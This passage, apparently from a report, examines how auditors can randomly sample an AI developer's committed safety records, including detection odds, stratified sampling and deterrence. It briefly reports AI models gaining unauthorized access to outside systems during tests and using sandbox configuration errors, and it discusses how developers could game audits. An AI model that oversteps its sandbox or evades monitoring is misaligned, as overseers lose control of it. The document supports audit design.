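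There are about 2^2018 possible samples of 300 records from 12,000, and a 256-bit seed can produce only a tiny fraction of them. This does not help the developer, who cannot predict which samples are possible before the beacons publish their values.

Anyone can use the signed statement, the two beacon values and the program to repeat the draw and compare the result with the record numbers the auditor reports. None of this reveals what the records contain. Eastlake recommends allowing about a week for such checks.

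The check is convincing only if the developer and the auditor settled every choice in advance. Kelsey and colleagues list what to specify, including the beacon, the exact pulse, the number of items, the program and what to do if something goes wrong. A developer that could choose the pulse afterward could rig the sample with that choice alone. NIST publishes 1,440 pulses a day, and about 68 of them would produce a sample that missed all 120 failing records. The invented developer's signed statement should therefore include these choices and a hash of the program.

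The list must not change after publication, because adding or removing even one entry alters the divisors and can change every later pick. Eastlake's advice for a volunteer whose eligibility is in doubt is to leave the name in and skip it if it comes up. A safety audit should be stricter and open every record it draws, including any that the developer says it committed by mistake. Allowing replacements would encourage developers to lose records. In a draft update of the IETF method, Eastlake (2024) notes that if the order of replacements is public, a volunteer who declines can in effect hand the seat to a known person. Similarly, a developer could calculate which harmless record would replace a failing one.

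### Random and targeted requests

An auditor following a tip, such as the one about the rushed March release, can request specific records whether or not they came up in the draw. Financial auditors distinguish the two kinds of selection. The FRC, the UK's audit regulator, points to a standard that lists "selecting specific items" separately from audit sampling. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of public companies in the US, said in an earlier version of its standard that every item in the population should have a chance of being selected for a sample.

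Pooling randomly drawn records with hand-picked ones would bias the estimate. Suppose the auditor finds 3 failing records among the 300 random ones, which suggests about 120 in the whole population. Following a tip, it then opens 40 more and finds 10 failing. The pooled result, 13 out of 340, would suggest about 460 failing records, because the auditor chose the extra 40 where it expected failures. If the developer had recommended those 40 instead, the estimate would probably be too low.

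The auditor should therefore publish the 300 random record numbers as soon as the seed is available, and keep a separate list of targeted requests with the reason for each. Targeted records do not count toward the 300. If a record appears on both lists, it stays in the random sample, because it would have been drawn anyway. If a random record fails and the auditor asks to see related ones, those go on the targeted list. Findings from both lists matter, but only the random sample supports a statement about the thousands of records that nobody opened.

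### When to issue a challenge and how long to wait

A surprise inspection normally stops a company from tidying its files before the inspectors arrive. Commitments already do this for the invented developer's 12,000 records, so the regular quarterly draw can happen on an announced date. Surprise is more useful for older records. If auditors only drew from the latest quarter, the developer could let its older files and salts go missing. An occasional unannounced draw from any earlier quarter within the retention period would give it a reason to keep them.

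But an auditor who can pick any moment for a draw can also wait for a pulse that gives a convenient sample. To prevent this, the auditor could publish, months in advance, a salted hash of the chosen date, time and quarter, and reveal them on the day of the draw. The developer would not know when the draw was coming, and the auditor would have chosen the time before the pulse existed. Every further draw needs a new pulse, because anyone can calculate all future picks from an old seed.

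The developer also needs a deadline for opening the records. It cannot edit them, but without a deadline it could stall, or its staff could use the time to agree on an explanation for a bad record. *Peel and Vote*, by Nolan, Vazirinejad and colleagues, describes this weakness in VAULT, an earlier scheme for auditing elections. If the election authority does not open its commitments, the audit stalls and the auditors have to assume the worst about them. The hypothetical developer could have two working days to hand over routine runs and ten for dangerous-capability reports, which may need a security review first. Any record still unopened at the deadline would count as failing.

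That penalty may be too weak for the worst records. A developer might well accept one unexplained failure in the statistics to avoid showing an auditor that it had released a model against its own safety team's advice. So when a developer misses a deadline, the auditor should also make targeted requests for everything connected with the missing record, starting with any approvals that relied on it.

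## How many records to open

An auditor who opens 300 of the hypothetical developer's 12,000 records is very likely to catch a widespread problem but unlikely to catch an isolated one. The sample will very probably include at least one record that shows a breach if there are 120 of them, but will very probably miss it if there is only one.

### The chance of drawing a failing record

Let N be the number of records in the population, d the number that fail and n the number the auditor opens. C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are C(N, n) possible samples, and a fair draw makes them all equally likely. A sample misses every failing record only if all n of its records come from the other N − d, and C(N − d, n) samples do. If examiners recognize every failing record they open, the detection probability is therefore

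```
detection probability = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)
```

For 120 failing records and 300 openings, this comes to 95.3 percent, leaving the 4.7 percent chance of escape given in the earlier discussion of seeds. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for checking that a provider fine-tuned a language model as agreed, uses the same formula. It assumes that the set of bad steps is fixed by the time the random value appears, and that both sides have already declared the test for a bad step.

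A simpler formula needs only the failing share, f = d/N:

```
detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^n
```

This approximation assumes that the auditor puts each record back before drawing the next. In reality, each harmless record the auditor removes slightly raises the share of failing records among the rest, so the approximation is slightly low. In the invented example, it gives 95.1 percent. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues also give an upper limit in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, using the share of failing records among those left at the last draw. Here that share would be 120 of 11,701, which gives a limit of 95.5 percent.

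The approximation works well when the sample is a small part of the population. *ISPM No. 31 Methodologies for sampling of consignments*, a plant-health standard, therefore uses the exact distribution for small lots and approximations for large ones. When the sample is a large part of the population, the approximation can give a sample size larger than the population. To catch a single failing record among 12,000 with 95 percent probability, an auditor would need to open 11,400 records, but the approximation gives about 35,900, about three times as many as exist.

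An auditor can also decide separately whether to open each record. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) proposes an open network of AI computers that hashes each job's receipt together with a public random value generated later, and audits the job if the result falls below a threshold. Anyone can check the decision for one job without repeating the whole draw. If each record has probability p of selection, the chance of catching at least one of d failing records is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^d. At 2.5 percent, the invented developer would usually have to open between 265 and 335 records, and the audit would have a 95.2 percent chance of catching at least one of 120 failing records.

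The two methods differ more in small populations. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* gives an example of 100 items, half of them bad, and a sampling rate of 1 percent. Drawing exactly one item catches a bad one half the time, but deciding on each item separately catches one only 39.5 percent of the time, because it often selects nothing.

### Catching a share or catching a number

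For the invented developer's 12,000 records, the exact formula gives these results:

| Failing records | Share of all records | Chance that 300 openings include at least one | Openings needed for a 95% chance | Reading time at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1% | 95.3% | 295 | 98 hours |
| 60 | 0.5% | 78.2% | 583 | 194 hours |
| 12 | 0.1% | 26.2% | 2,650 | 883 hours |
| 5 | 0.04% | 11.9% | about 5,400 | 1,800 hours |
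| 1 | 0.008% | 2.5% | 11,400 | 3,800 hours |

Doubling the sample to 600 would raise the chance of catching at least one of 120 failing records from 95.3 to 99.8 percent, and the chance of catching at least one of five from 11.9 to only 22.6 percent. When very few records fail, finding one by random sampling saves little work compared with reading everything.

Population size affects these two goals very differently. The next table shows how many openings give a 95 percent chance of detection in files one-tenth the size of the invented developer's, the same size, and ten times the size.

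| Records in the population | Openings needed if 1% of records fail | Openings needed if five records fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 264 | 540 |
| 12,000 | 295 | 5,408 |
| 120,000 | 298 | 54,086 |

If 1 percent of the records fail, the first draw has a 1 percent chance of finding a failing record, whatever the size of the file. About 300 draws are enough, and removing opened records from the pool changes the odds noticeably only in a small file. If exactly five records fail, their share shrinks as the file grows, so each draw is less likely to find one.

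Research on other kinds of data shows the same contrast. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) finds that the cost of catching a given share of damaged files stays roughly constant as the collection grows. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) considers tampering with a 7-billion-parameter model stored as a compressed file of about 27 million blocks. If an attacker changes one block, a spot check must cover more than 25 million blocks to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the change. The paper concludes that recomputing the whole file makes more sense when feasible.

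The percentage of records opened is therefore a poor measure of an audit's strength without the total number of records. In an example from *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), an attacker has altered 10 percent of the 1,000 blocks in an AI computation. A client who checks 1 percent of the blocks, or ten, has about a 65 percent chance of finding an altered one. If there were 100,000 blocks with 10 percent altered, checking 1 percent would mean 1,000 checks, and the client would be practically certain to find one.

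Opening a fixed percentage of the records protects against dilution with harmless ones, so the auditor could combine it with a fixed minimum and open 2.5 percent of the records or 300, whichever is more.

The number d counts failing records, and one breach may produce several. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a scheme for proving that a provider ran a language model correctly, splits a computation into chunks and samples the links between them. If a cheater fabricates one intermediate result between two honest chunks, two links fail. Similarly, a false score in an evaluation report might conflict with both the routine run that produced it and the approval that relied on it. If an examiner could find the breach from either of two records, the chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one of them would be 4.9 percent instead of 2.5 percent.

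Repeating audits also raises the chance of finding a failing record. *Seal, Then Sample* gives the combined detection probability of k independent audits, each with detection probability p, as 1 − (1 − p)^k. If the invented developer produced five failing records every quarter, the auditor would have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one within a year. One annual audit that opened 1,200 of 48,000 records would have the same chance, but the auditor might find a January breach much later. *Learning-Driven Adaptive Audit Scheduling* (2026) describes this trade-off for stored data. Waiting lets more damage accumulate, so the next audit is more likely to find some, but the damage also goes undetected for longer.

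### What a clean sample supports

When all 300 opened records pass, the auditor can use the formula in reverse to set an upper limit on how many of the others fail. If 118 or more of the 12,000 records failed, fewer than 5 percent of possible 300-record samples would contain no failures. The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that at most 117 fail, which is just under 1 percent. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of clean openings, gives nearly the same answer (3/300, or 1 percent). The hardware-based design for checking AI data centers puts the limit for 300 clean checks at 0.99 percent.

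This does not mean that the developer has a 95 percent chance of having complied. A failing share below 1 percent could still mean as many as 117 failing records. A developer that made one reckless release decision and otherwise kept perfect records would get a clean sample 97.5 percent of the time.

The 95 percent also describes how often the method works. The probability that a particular developer complied, given a clean sample of 300 records, depends on what one believed beforehand. If half of all developers have no failing records and the other half have 120 each, nearly all clean samples come from compliant developers, so a developer with a clean sample has a 95.5 percent chance of being compliant. If the other half have only five failing records each, most of them also pass, and the chance is just 53 percent. If only one developer in ten complies and the rest have 120 failing records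 each, the chance is 70 percent.

An audit report should therefore state the result as an upper limit on the share of records that fail, along with the confidence level and the number of records opened. It should not present the 95 percent confidence level as a score for the company.

### When examiners miss what they open

All these figures assume that an examiner who opens a failing record sees that it fails. That is reasonable when the examiner is a program comparing hashes, but an expert reading a forty-page report may overlook a weak test or believe a false explanation. If r is the recognition rate, the chance that a failing record gets past the examiner is 1 − r, and the approximate formula becomes

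```
detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − r × f)^n
```

If 1 percent of records fail and the auditor opens 300, the chance of detecting a failure is about 95 percent. That chance drops to about 78 percent if the auditor recognizes only half of the failing records it opens, and the auditor would need to open nearly 600 records to bring it back to 95 percent. At that recognition rate, finding no failures in 300 records would show with 95 percent confidence only that less than about 2 percent of records fail.

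An audit can work with a very low recognition rate if each check takes little time. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing whether a provider runs its language model honestly, gives an example in which the provider cheats on 10 percent of requests and the test recognizes only 1 percent of the cheating. Auditing about 3,000 requests gives a 95 percent chance of detection. A perfect test would need only 29, but 3,000 is still a tiny fraction of the billions of requests a large service may handle each day. But reviewing 3,000 safety records at 20 minutes each would take 1,000 hours.

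Opening more records may not be enough to find an isolated breach. If only one record fails and examiners recognize half of failing records, even an auditor who opened all 12,000 would have only a 50 percent chance of finding it. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, calls this kind of problem nonsampling risk. It says that failing to recognize misstatements in the documents examined would make a procedure ineffective even if auditors examined every item.

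The 78 percent figure also assumes that examiners miss records independently of one another, but their mistakes may have a common cause. Suppose examiners always recognize half of all concealment methods and never recognize the other half. Their average recognition rate is still one half, but a developer that uses one method throughout has about a 52 percent chance of escaping detection, because opening more records does not help against a method that examiners never recognize. Sending the same records to a second examiner with different expertise would help more.

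Examiners may also see breaches where there are none. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* therefore rates its judges by the share of audited cheating they recognize and the share of honest work they wrongly flag. If examiners wrongly flagged 1 percent of compliant records, a fully compliant developer would have about a 95 percent chance of at least one accusation among 300 opened records, so the auditor should have any flagged record read a second time before counting it as failing. To estimate both rates, the auditor could give examiners mock records, some with known faults.

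### How other fields choose a sample size

Similar calculations support audits of stored data, nuclear material and company accounts, but each field counts something different as a defect.

| Use | What counts as a defect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provable data possession | A block of a file that the storage company has corrupted or deleted | Checking 460 of 10,000 blocks detects damage to 1% of them with over 99% probability |
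| Nuclear safeguards | An item whose measured contents differ significantly from the declared amount | Inspecting 470 of 12,000 containers gives a 95% chance of catching one of 75 falsified ones |
| Financial tests of controls | A case in which staff did not follow a prescribed procedure | 60 items with no deviations can support a tolerable deviation rate of 5% |

Provable data possession lets a client check that a storage company still has a file without downloading it. Sampling alone is weak at detecting the loss of only a few blocks, so Ateniese and colleagues add redundant blocks that let the client reconstruct small amounts of lost data. The company would then have to destroy many blocks to cause permanent damage, and a sample would probably detect that. With reasonable settings, the redundancy cuts the chance of undetected permanent damage from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion. Safety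 records have no equivalent protection, because a few hundred sound evaluation reports do not make up for a reckless release decision.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, starts from the amount of material whose loss would matter. Inspectors divide it by the average amount in each item and round up to get D, the smallest number of items someone would have to empty. The IAEA's safeguards glossary then gives the sample size as

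```
n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up
```

where β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion. An older technical manual from the IAEA works through a case that happens to involve 12,000 items, each holding 20 kilograms of uranium. Diverting 1,500 kilograms would mean emptying 75 of them, so a 95 percent chance of detection requires 470 inspections. One defective item among them counts as detection.

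For the invented developer's 120 failing records, the IAEA formula requires opening 296 records, one more than the exact calculation. Krieger and Burr show in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the formula never requires more than three extra items in cases relevant to nuclear safeguards.

The IAEA also classifies defects by how hard they are to detect. An item with a gross defect is missing all or most of its declared material, one with a partial defect is missing some fraction, and one with a bias defect is missing only a little. Someone who takes a little from each item must tamper with more items to get the same amount, so a sample is more likely to include one, but inspectors need more precise measurements to notice the loss. They therefore divide the sample among methods of different precision. A developer could likewise falsify a few evaluation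 reports outright or slightly improve the results in hundreds. An auditor might check every opened report for obvious contradictions and rerun the tests behind a smaller number.

The glossary lists detection targets of 20, 50 and 90 percent, but notes that the actual chance of detection may be lower because it also depends on how well inspectors identify defects. Even a 20 percent chance of detection may deter a state that has a lot to lose, but it gives little assurance to anyone who needs to know whether material is missing.

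To choose D for safety records, an auditor has to judge how much harm bad records could do. The auditor might tolerate isolated errors in routine runs and set D to 120. A single bad release approval could be serious enough to set D to 1, and the formula would then require opening 95 percent of the approvals.

Financial auditors face a similar choice when they test a company's controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve every payment. They use attribute sampling, in which each item either has the required property or lacks it. Auditors call it discovery sampling when they only want to find at least one deviation if deviations are common enough to matter. Under the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), a UK version of the international standard, auditors set a tolerable rate of deviation and choose a sample large enough to reduce sampling risk to an acceptably low level. According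 to the standard, population size has a negligible effect on sample size when the population is large. The IAASB (2026), which writes the international standards, has proposed revising three related standards but not the one on sampling.

Under *AS 2315*, an auditor who tolerates deviations in 5 percent of cases and finds none among 60 items may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low. Finding two or more deviations may make that risk unacceptable. If 5 percent of items were deviations, a sample of 60 would miss them all less than 5 percent of the time. The PCAOB considers 5 percent or less a reasonable tolerance when the auditor relies heavily on the control and needs a high degree of assurance from the sample.

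That tolerance would be far too generous for most safety records. Even if all sixty records opened from the invented developer's file passed, the file could still contain about 580 failing records. The PCAOB notes that a deviation does not always mean the accounts are wrong, since a payment without a recorded approval may still be proper. Financial auditors can also combine the sample with other evidence about the same accounts. A missing signature on a routine test run might be similarly minor, but a dangerous-capability report that hides a failed test is the harm the audit is meant to find. The definition of a failing record should therefore separate clerical lapses from substantive breaches, with a different tolerable rate for each.

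### Sampling in stages

An auditor can open the sample in stages. If one in ten of the invented developer's records failed, the first 100 openings would almost certainly include a failure, and the auditor could start investigating after about 33 hours of reading instead of 100. Staging saves no time if all the records are sound, because the auditor still needs 300 openings without a failure to support an upper limit of about 1 percent on the failure rate. An auditor who stops at the first failing record knows that a problem exists but has little idea how many records fail.

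A second stage can also make an audit fairer to a developer with a few minor lapses. Suppose the auditor opens 300 of the invented developer's records to test for widespread clerical errors. The developer passes if none of them has an error and fails if two or more do. If exactly one does, the auditor opens another 300, and the developer passes only if none of those has an error.

| Records with clerical errors | Chance of passing with one stage | Chance of passing with two stages |
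|---|---|---|
| 12 | 74% | 91% |
| 120 | 4.7% | 5.4% |

The second chance helps the developer with 12 errors much more than the one with 120, and the auditor opens only about 370 records on average for the developer with 12. The rule would be unsuitable for serious breaches, where even one failing record calls for an investigation whatever the second stage finds. ISO 28596 (ISO, 2022), a standard for two-stage audits of this general kind, sets the two sample sizes to minimize the expected total.

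The developer and the auditor must agree on the stages and stopping rules before they know the seed. The FRC's standard allows auditors to extend a sample when the first results do not support a conclusion, which makes sense when the auditor is independent and acting in good faith. But if the rules left open whether to extend the sample, an auditor who wanted to please its client could keep drawing until it got a clean batch and then report only that batch. The second stage, like any further draw, needs a new random value.

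The IAEA uses the term "two stage" differently, to mean sampling items that sit inside containers, such as fuel assemblies in baskets. Safety records can have the same structure. A routine evaluation run might contain 500 transcripts, and an examiner might have time to read only 20, chosen at random. If five of the 500 show the model behaving dangerously, the examiner has an 18.5 percent chance of reading any of them. The recognition rate for that record therefore cannot exceed 18.5 percent, even with a highly skilled examiner, unless something else in the record reveals the problem.

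## Rare but serious violations

One improper release approval can do more harm than a hundred careless test logs, but a uniform random sample is far more likely to include one of the logs. If 100 of the hypothetical developer's 12,000 records are careless logs, an auditor who opens 300 records at random has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one. If the only failing record is an improper approval, the chance of finding it is 2.5 percent. More than one in five such samples would include none of the 60 release approvals.

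Serious violations can also occur among routine tests. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorized access to real-world systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 items from its cybersecurity testing. If ten of them recorded such an intrusion, a random sample of 300 would have only about a 2 percent chance of including any of the ten.

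An auditor can improve the odds of detecting a rare violation by sampling the most important records more heavily, using the links between records, or repeating the audit. Even a low chance of detection may deter a developer that has a lot to lose.

### Sampling important records more heavily

A stratum is a class of records that the auditor samples at a separate rate. The hypothetical developer's files already fall into three classes, and the auditor can divide the same 300 openings unequally among them.

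| Stratum | Records | Opened | Chance of opening one particular record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release and safeguard approvals | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation reports | 540 | 140 | 25.9% |
| Routine evaluation runs | 11,400 | 100 | 0.9% |

This plan catches even a single failing approval, provided that the examiner recognizes it, and makes the auditor about ten times as likely to open a single failing capability report. However, it is less likely to detect failures among the routine runs. If 1 percent of them fail, a uniform sample of 300 has about a 94 percent chance of including at least one failure, compared with about 64 percent for the 100 openings in this plan. The tradeoff seems worthwhile if the routine failures are mostly clerical.

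One seed can serve every stratum if the program hashes it together with the stratum's name before each draw. If the auditor finds no failures, the result supports a separate statement about each stratum. The auditor has seen every approval, and can say with 95 percent confidence that at most 9 of the 540 capability reports fail. For the routine runs, the limit is just under 3 percent, or about 330 runs.

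The auditor can no longer estimate the overall failure rate directly from the whole sample. If 3 of the 140 opened reports fail and no other sampled record does, the raw rate is 1 percent, which would suggest 120 failing records among the 12,000. To get the correct estimate, the auditor divides the number of failures in each stratum by that stratum's sampling rate and adds the results, which gives about 12 (3 × 540/140).

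The plan also takes longer, even though it opens the same number of records. If approvals and capability reports take an hour each to review and routine runs take 18 minutes, the average over the whole file is about 20 minutes. A uniform sample of 300 records would take about 100 hours, but the unequal sample would take 230, because 200 of its 300 records take an hour each.

Managers who know that an outside examiner will open every approval may write approvals for the examiner and keep their real reasons in a chat thread. The approvals would then look better without the decisions improving, so the examiner should also read the reports that each approval relied on.

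### Who decides which class a record belongs to

Unequal sampling rates give the developer a reason to misfile its worst records. If the developer files a failing approval as a routine run, the chance that the auditor opens it drops from 100 percent to 0.9 percent. That chance would be 2.5 percent in a uniform sample, so a stratified audit with poor checks on how records are filed can be worse than a uniform one.

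The developer has to sort the records into classes, because the auditor has not seen them. But the auditor or a regulator can write the definitions, and should base them on what a record does, not what the developer calls it. Any record that authorizes a release would count as an approval, even if its title is "deployment checklist". A misfiled record should count as failing regardless of its contents. A program could also check all 11,400 routine records for required fields such as test scores and start and end times, which a release decision does not have. Finally, the developer could give the auditor a one-line description of each record and let the auditor move suspicious ones into a more heavily sampled class before the seed exists.

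Even honest sorting can put a serious record in the wrong stratum, because the class depends on what staff intended rather than on what happened. The intrusions at Anthropic took place during tests, and the hypothetical auditor samples test runs at the lowest rate. Dividing that stratum further would help. If 400 of the routine runs gave a model hacking tools, the auditor could open 50 of those and 50 of the other 11,000. The chance of opening any particular run with hacking tools would rise from 0.9 to 12.5 percent, but the chance of noticing a 1 percent failure rate among the other runs would fall to about 40 percent.

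Software can screen the records that people have no time to read. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes running automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations to look for models that had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. The monitors found no escapes from evaluations run inside Anthropic's sandbox tooling. They did find configuration errors that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems. An auditor could put the runs that such a monitor flags in a separate stratum and open most of them. The auditor would still need a random sample of the unflagged runs to estimate how much the monitor misses, especially if the developer built it.

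### Links between records

An event usually leaves traces in several records, and someone who wants to hide it has to conceal all of them. Suppose a safeguard at the hypothetical developer fails its tests, and nine routine runs show the failures but three evaluation reports say that it passed. An examiner who opened any of these 12 records and compared it with the others would find the contradiction. A uniform sample of 300 records has about a 26 percent chance of including at least one of the 12, compared with 2.5 percent if there were only one such record. The unequal plan raises the chance to about 63 percent because it opens a quarter of all reports.

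Daily roots make such contradictions hard to repair. The developer commits to the text of each test run on the evening it finishes, perhaps weeks before anyone writes the reports. If someone later wants to report a better score, they cannot change the runs to support it.

But an examiner who opens one of the nine runs sees only an accurate record of a failed test. To detect the breach, the examiner must also find the report that describes the test as a success. Although a report can contain the hashes of the runs it summarizes, a run cannot contain the report's hash because the report is written later. The developer should therefore also commit an index that lists, for each record, the later records that cite it. If examiners followed these links successfully only half the time, the uniform sample's chance of detecting the breach would fall from 26 percent to about 14 percent.

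Twelve links are also far fewer than the auditor needs. A uniform sample of 300 records would have a 95 percent chance of finding the event only if concealing it made about 118 records inconsistent.

### How storage checks make small deletions detectable

Cryptographers who work on remote storage can create links artificially. A proof of retrievability is a short check that a storage company still holds a customer's file in recoverable form. *PORs*, by Juels and Kaliski, describes a scheme in which the customer encrypts the file and hides random check blocks, called sentinels, among the real ones before uploading it. The company cannot tell the sentinels from the real blocks. Later the customer asks for the values at some of the sentinels' positions. If the company has corrupted a fifth of the file, each sentinel checked has about a 1/5 chance of revealing the corruption, so checking a few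 hundred is practically certain to reveal it.

Sentinels would almost never reveal the loss of three bits. As in provable data possession, Juels and Kaliski handle small losses with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant data for repairs. They estimate that sentinels typically make up about 2 percent of the stored file and that the whole scheme can enlarge a big file by as little as 15 percent.

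The code works only if the company does not know which blocks protect one another. *Robust Remote Data Checking* (Curtmola, Khan and Burns, 2008) uses the example of a code that turns each group of four blocks into six, any four of which can rebuild the group. A file of 12,000 stored blocks would have 2,000 such groups. If the company knew the groups, it could destroy data by deleting three blocks from one of them, and a spot check of 300 blocks would detect the deletion only about 7 percent of the time. If the customer shuffles and encrypts the blocks to hide the groups, the company has to delete at random. It would then need to delete about 320 blocks to have an even chance of removing three from the same group, and the same spot check would detect that more than 99.9 percent of the time.

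None of this would expose a safety record that was false when written, because a code would preserve a fabricated test score as well as a real one. Curtmola and colleagues also have the customer do the encoding, because they do not trust the storage company. But an AI developer writes its own records and would encode them itself, so it would know all the groups.

Linked safety records have to come from people and systems that record the same event separately. If test software logs the run, a researcher writes the report and a manager signs the approval, a false entry in one record will probably conflict with another. But if someone alters the score before the software first saves it, the report and the approval will repeat the false number, and the records will all match.

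### Repeating the audit

A developer that breaks the rules every quarter gives the auditor repeated chances to catch it. With five failing records a quarter, the hypothetical developer has a 12 percent chance of being caught in each audit and about a 40 percent chance over a year. A stronger annual audit, with a 32 percent chance each time, would have about a 69 percent chance of catching it over three years.

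Repeating a check catches cheating quickly only when each check has a fairly high chance of success. *Audit-or-Cast* (Rojjha, Tandon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a voting protocol in which officials re-encode each voter's sealed ballot and post the result. The voter then either casts that ballot or challenges the officials to prove that they encoded it honestly, which voids the ballot and makes the voter start over. The officials have to decide whether to cheat before they know which the voter will choose. Each challenge has a one in two chance of catching a cheating official, so the chance of escaping ten challenges is about 1 in 1,000. By comparison, a violation has a 78 percent chance of escaping ten audits that each have a 2.5 percent chance of catching it.

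With a 12 percent chance of detection per audit, the hypothetical developer would more likely than not pass five quarterly audits in a row, and the auditor would need six years to reach a 95 percent chance of detection. By then the failing records might no longer matter. *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines the critical time as the period within which inspectors must detect a violation for the agreement to serve its purpose. For a dangerous model already on sale, that may be only days or weeks.

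This is another reason to treat approvals separately. An auditor who opens every approval doesn't need a seed, so doesn't have to wait for the end of the quarter. Sixty approvals a quarter is about five a week, so the auditor could read each one within days of the decision.

Repeating the audit does not improve the chance of catching a one-time violation unless the auditor samples again from the quarter in which it happened. Each further draw of 300 unopened records from that quarter adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of finding a single failing record. After four draws, the chance would be 10 percent and the auditor would have spent 400 hours reading.

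### Covert cheaters

An audit that would probably miss a violation can still prevent it if the developer is afraid of being caught. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) turns this idea into a cryptographic definition. Aumann and Lindell study protocols in which several parties compute a result from their combined secret data without showing the data to one another. Designers had usually assumed either that participants follow the protocol but try to learn more than they should, or that they will do anything. Protocols designed under the first assumption give weak protection, while those designed under the second are inefficient. Aumann and Lindell add a covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They think this describes many companies and governments, for which the embarrassment and bad press would be too damaging.

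Their definition includes a deterrence factor, ε. If a strategy would let a cheater succeed with probability p, the honest parties must catch the cheater with probability at least ε × p. One of their protocols resembles a sampling audit. One party prepares several scrambled copies of a program, and the other opens all but one to check that they are correct, then uses the last. With three copies, and a second setting also at three, ε is one half. With both at ten, it is about nine tenths. The three-copy version is only a constant factor slower than a protocol that offers just the weak protection.

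If the hypothetical developer has a single failing approval, a uniform random sample gives a deterrence factor of at most 0.025. Opening every approval raises the factor to the rate at which examiners recognize a failing approval when they see one.

Aumann and Lindell also distinguish between cheaters who keep their gains when caught and those who lose them. They point out that a bank robber is harder to deter if he can keep the money even when caught. A developer caught two months after an improper release is in much the same position, because it has already had two months of sales and may have beaten a rival to market.

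### The inspection game

How much detection is enough depends on what the cheater stands to gain and lose. Game theorists have studied this since the 1960s, when a US government agency commissioned work on arms-control inspections. In the basic model in Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, a party that obeys the rules gets nothing extra, one that breaks them unnoticed gains G, and one that the inspector catches loses L. If p is the detection probability, breaking the rules brings on average

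```
(1 − p) × G − p × L
```

The party does better to comply when this is negative, which happens when

```
p > G / (G + L)
```

If the gain equals the loss, the inspector has to catch more than half of all violations. If the loss is 99 times the gain, catching slightly more than 1 percent is enough. These thresholds apply when a caught cheater forfeits the gain. If a caught developer keeps it, p must exceed G/L, which is a stricter condition.

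The next table applies the first condition to a violation that would bring the invented developer $10 million, perhaps by letting it launch a model a few weeks early. It shows how large the loss from getting caught would have to be if the violation appears in only one record.

| Where the failing record is | Chance of opening it | Loss needed if examiners always recognize it | Loss needed if they recognize it half the time |
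|---|---|---|---|
| Any class, uniform sample | 2.5% | $390 million | $790 million |
| Approval, unequal rates | 100% | Any loss at all | $10 million |
| Capability report, unequal rates | 25.9% | $29 million | $67 million |
| Routine run, unequal rates | 0.9% | $1.1 billion | $2.3 billion |

Sampling the approvals more heavily deters violations far more than any plausible increase in penalties would. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that a developer that could hide a $10 million violation in one routine run would have little to fear from the audit. Avenhaus reports that in analyses of arms control, inspectors have to put more effort into the strata where violators gain the most, and that violations are concentrated there too. The hypothetical auditor's thin sampling of routine runs is therefore reasonable only if a developer would gain little by breaking the rules in one of them.

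### What the losses would be

Fines under the US state laws are too small to deter much. Illinois's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, so a 2.5 percent chance of detection makes the expected fine $25,000 at most. Under the condition above, the fine would outweigh a gain of up to about $25,600. According to Latham & Watkins, Illinois and New York allow up to $3 million for later violations, while California's limit is $1 million. At the same chance of detection, a $3 million fine raises the expected fine to only $75,000.

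The EU AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose AI models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. Even with a 2.5 percent chance of detection, the expected fine at that maximum would be $15 million, more than the $10 million gain in the table. But a regulator might impose much less for a single bad record. The record would also have to show a breach of the act itself, and a breach of the company's own safety framework may not qualify.

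Damage to a company's reputation could be larger than either kind of fine. A 0.1% fall in the value of a $400 billion developer would cost its owners $400 million, enough to meet the $390 million in the first row of the table. It is unclear whether investors and customers would react that strongly to one audit finding, and they can react only if they hear about it and believe it.

*Calling Out Cheaters* addresses the second condition. In the original covert model, someone who catches a cheater cannot prove it to anyone else. The paper adds a certificate that convinces outsiders, reveals nothing about the honest party's data and cannot be forged to frame an innocent party. It argues that public humiliation or legal consequences are so much more frightening than being caught only by the other party that even a small deterrence factor will be enough.

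Committed records come close to providing such a certificate. Anyone given an opened record, its salt, its inclusion proof and the developer's signed root can verify that the developer committed exactly that text, so an auditor could not have invented it. But outsiders would have to see the record, which may be confidential, and agree that it describes a breach.

### Announcing the sampling rates

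An audit's deterrent effect depends on what the developer believes about it beforehand. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) compares open and hidden audits of people or firms that try to game a classifier, a program that categorizes them. If the auditor publicly commits to a detection probability, gaming stops being worthwhile once that probability times the penalty equals the gain from gaming. If the auditor hides the probability, they act on their own estimate, and the same amount of auditing deters less when that estimate is too low. The invented auditor should therefore publish its rates of 100, 25.9 and 0.9 percent, even though the last is low.

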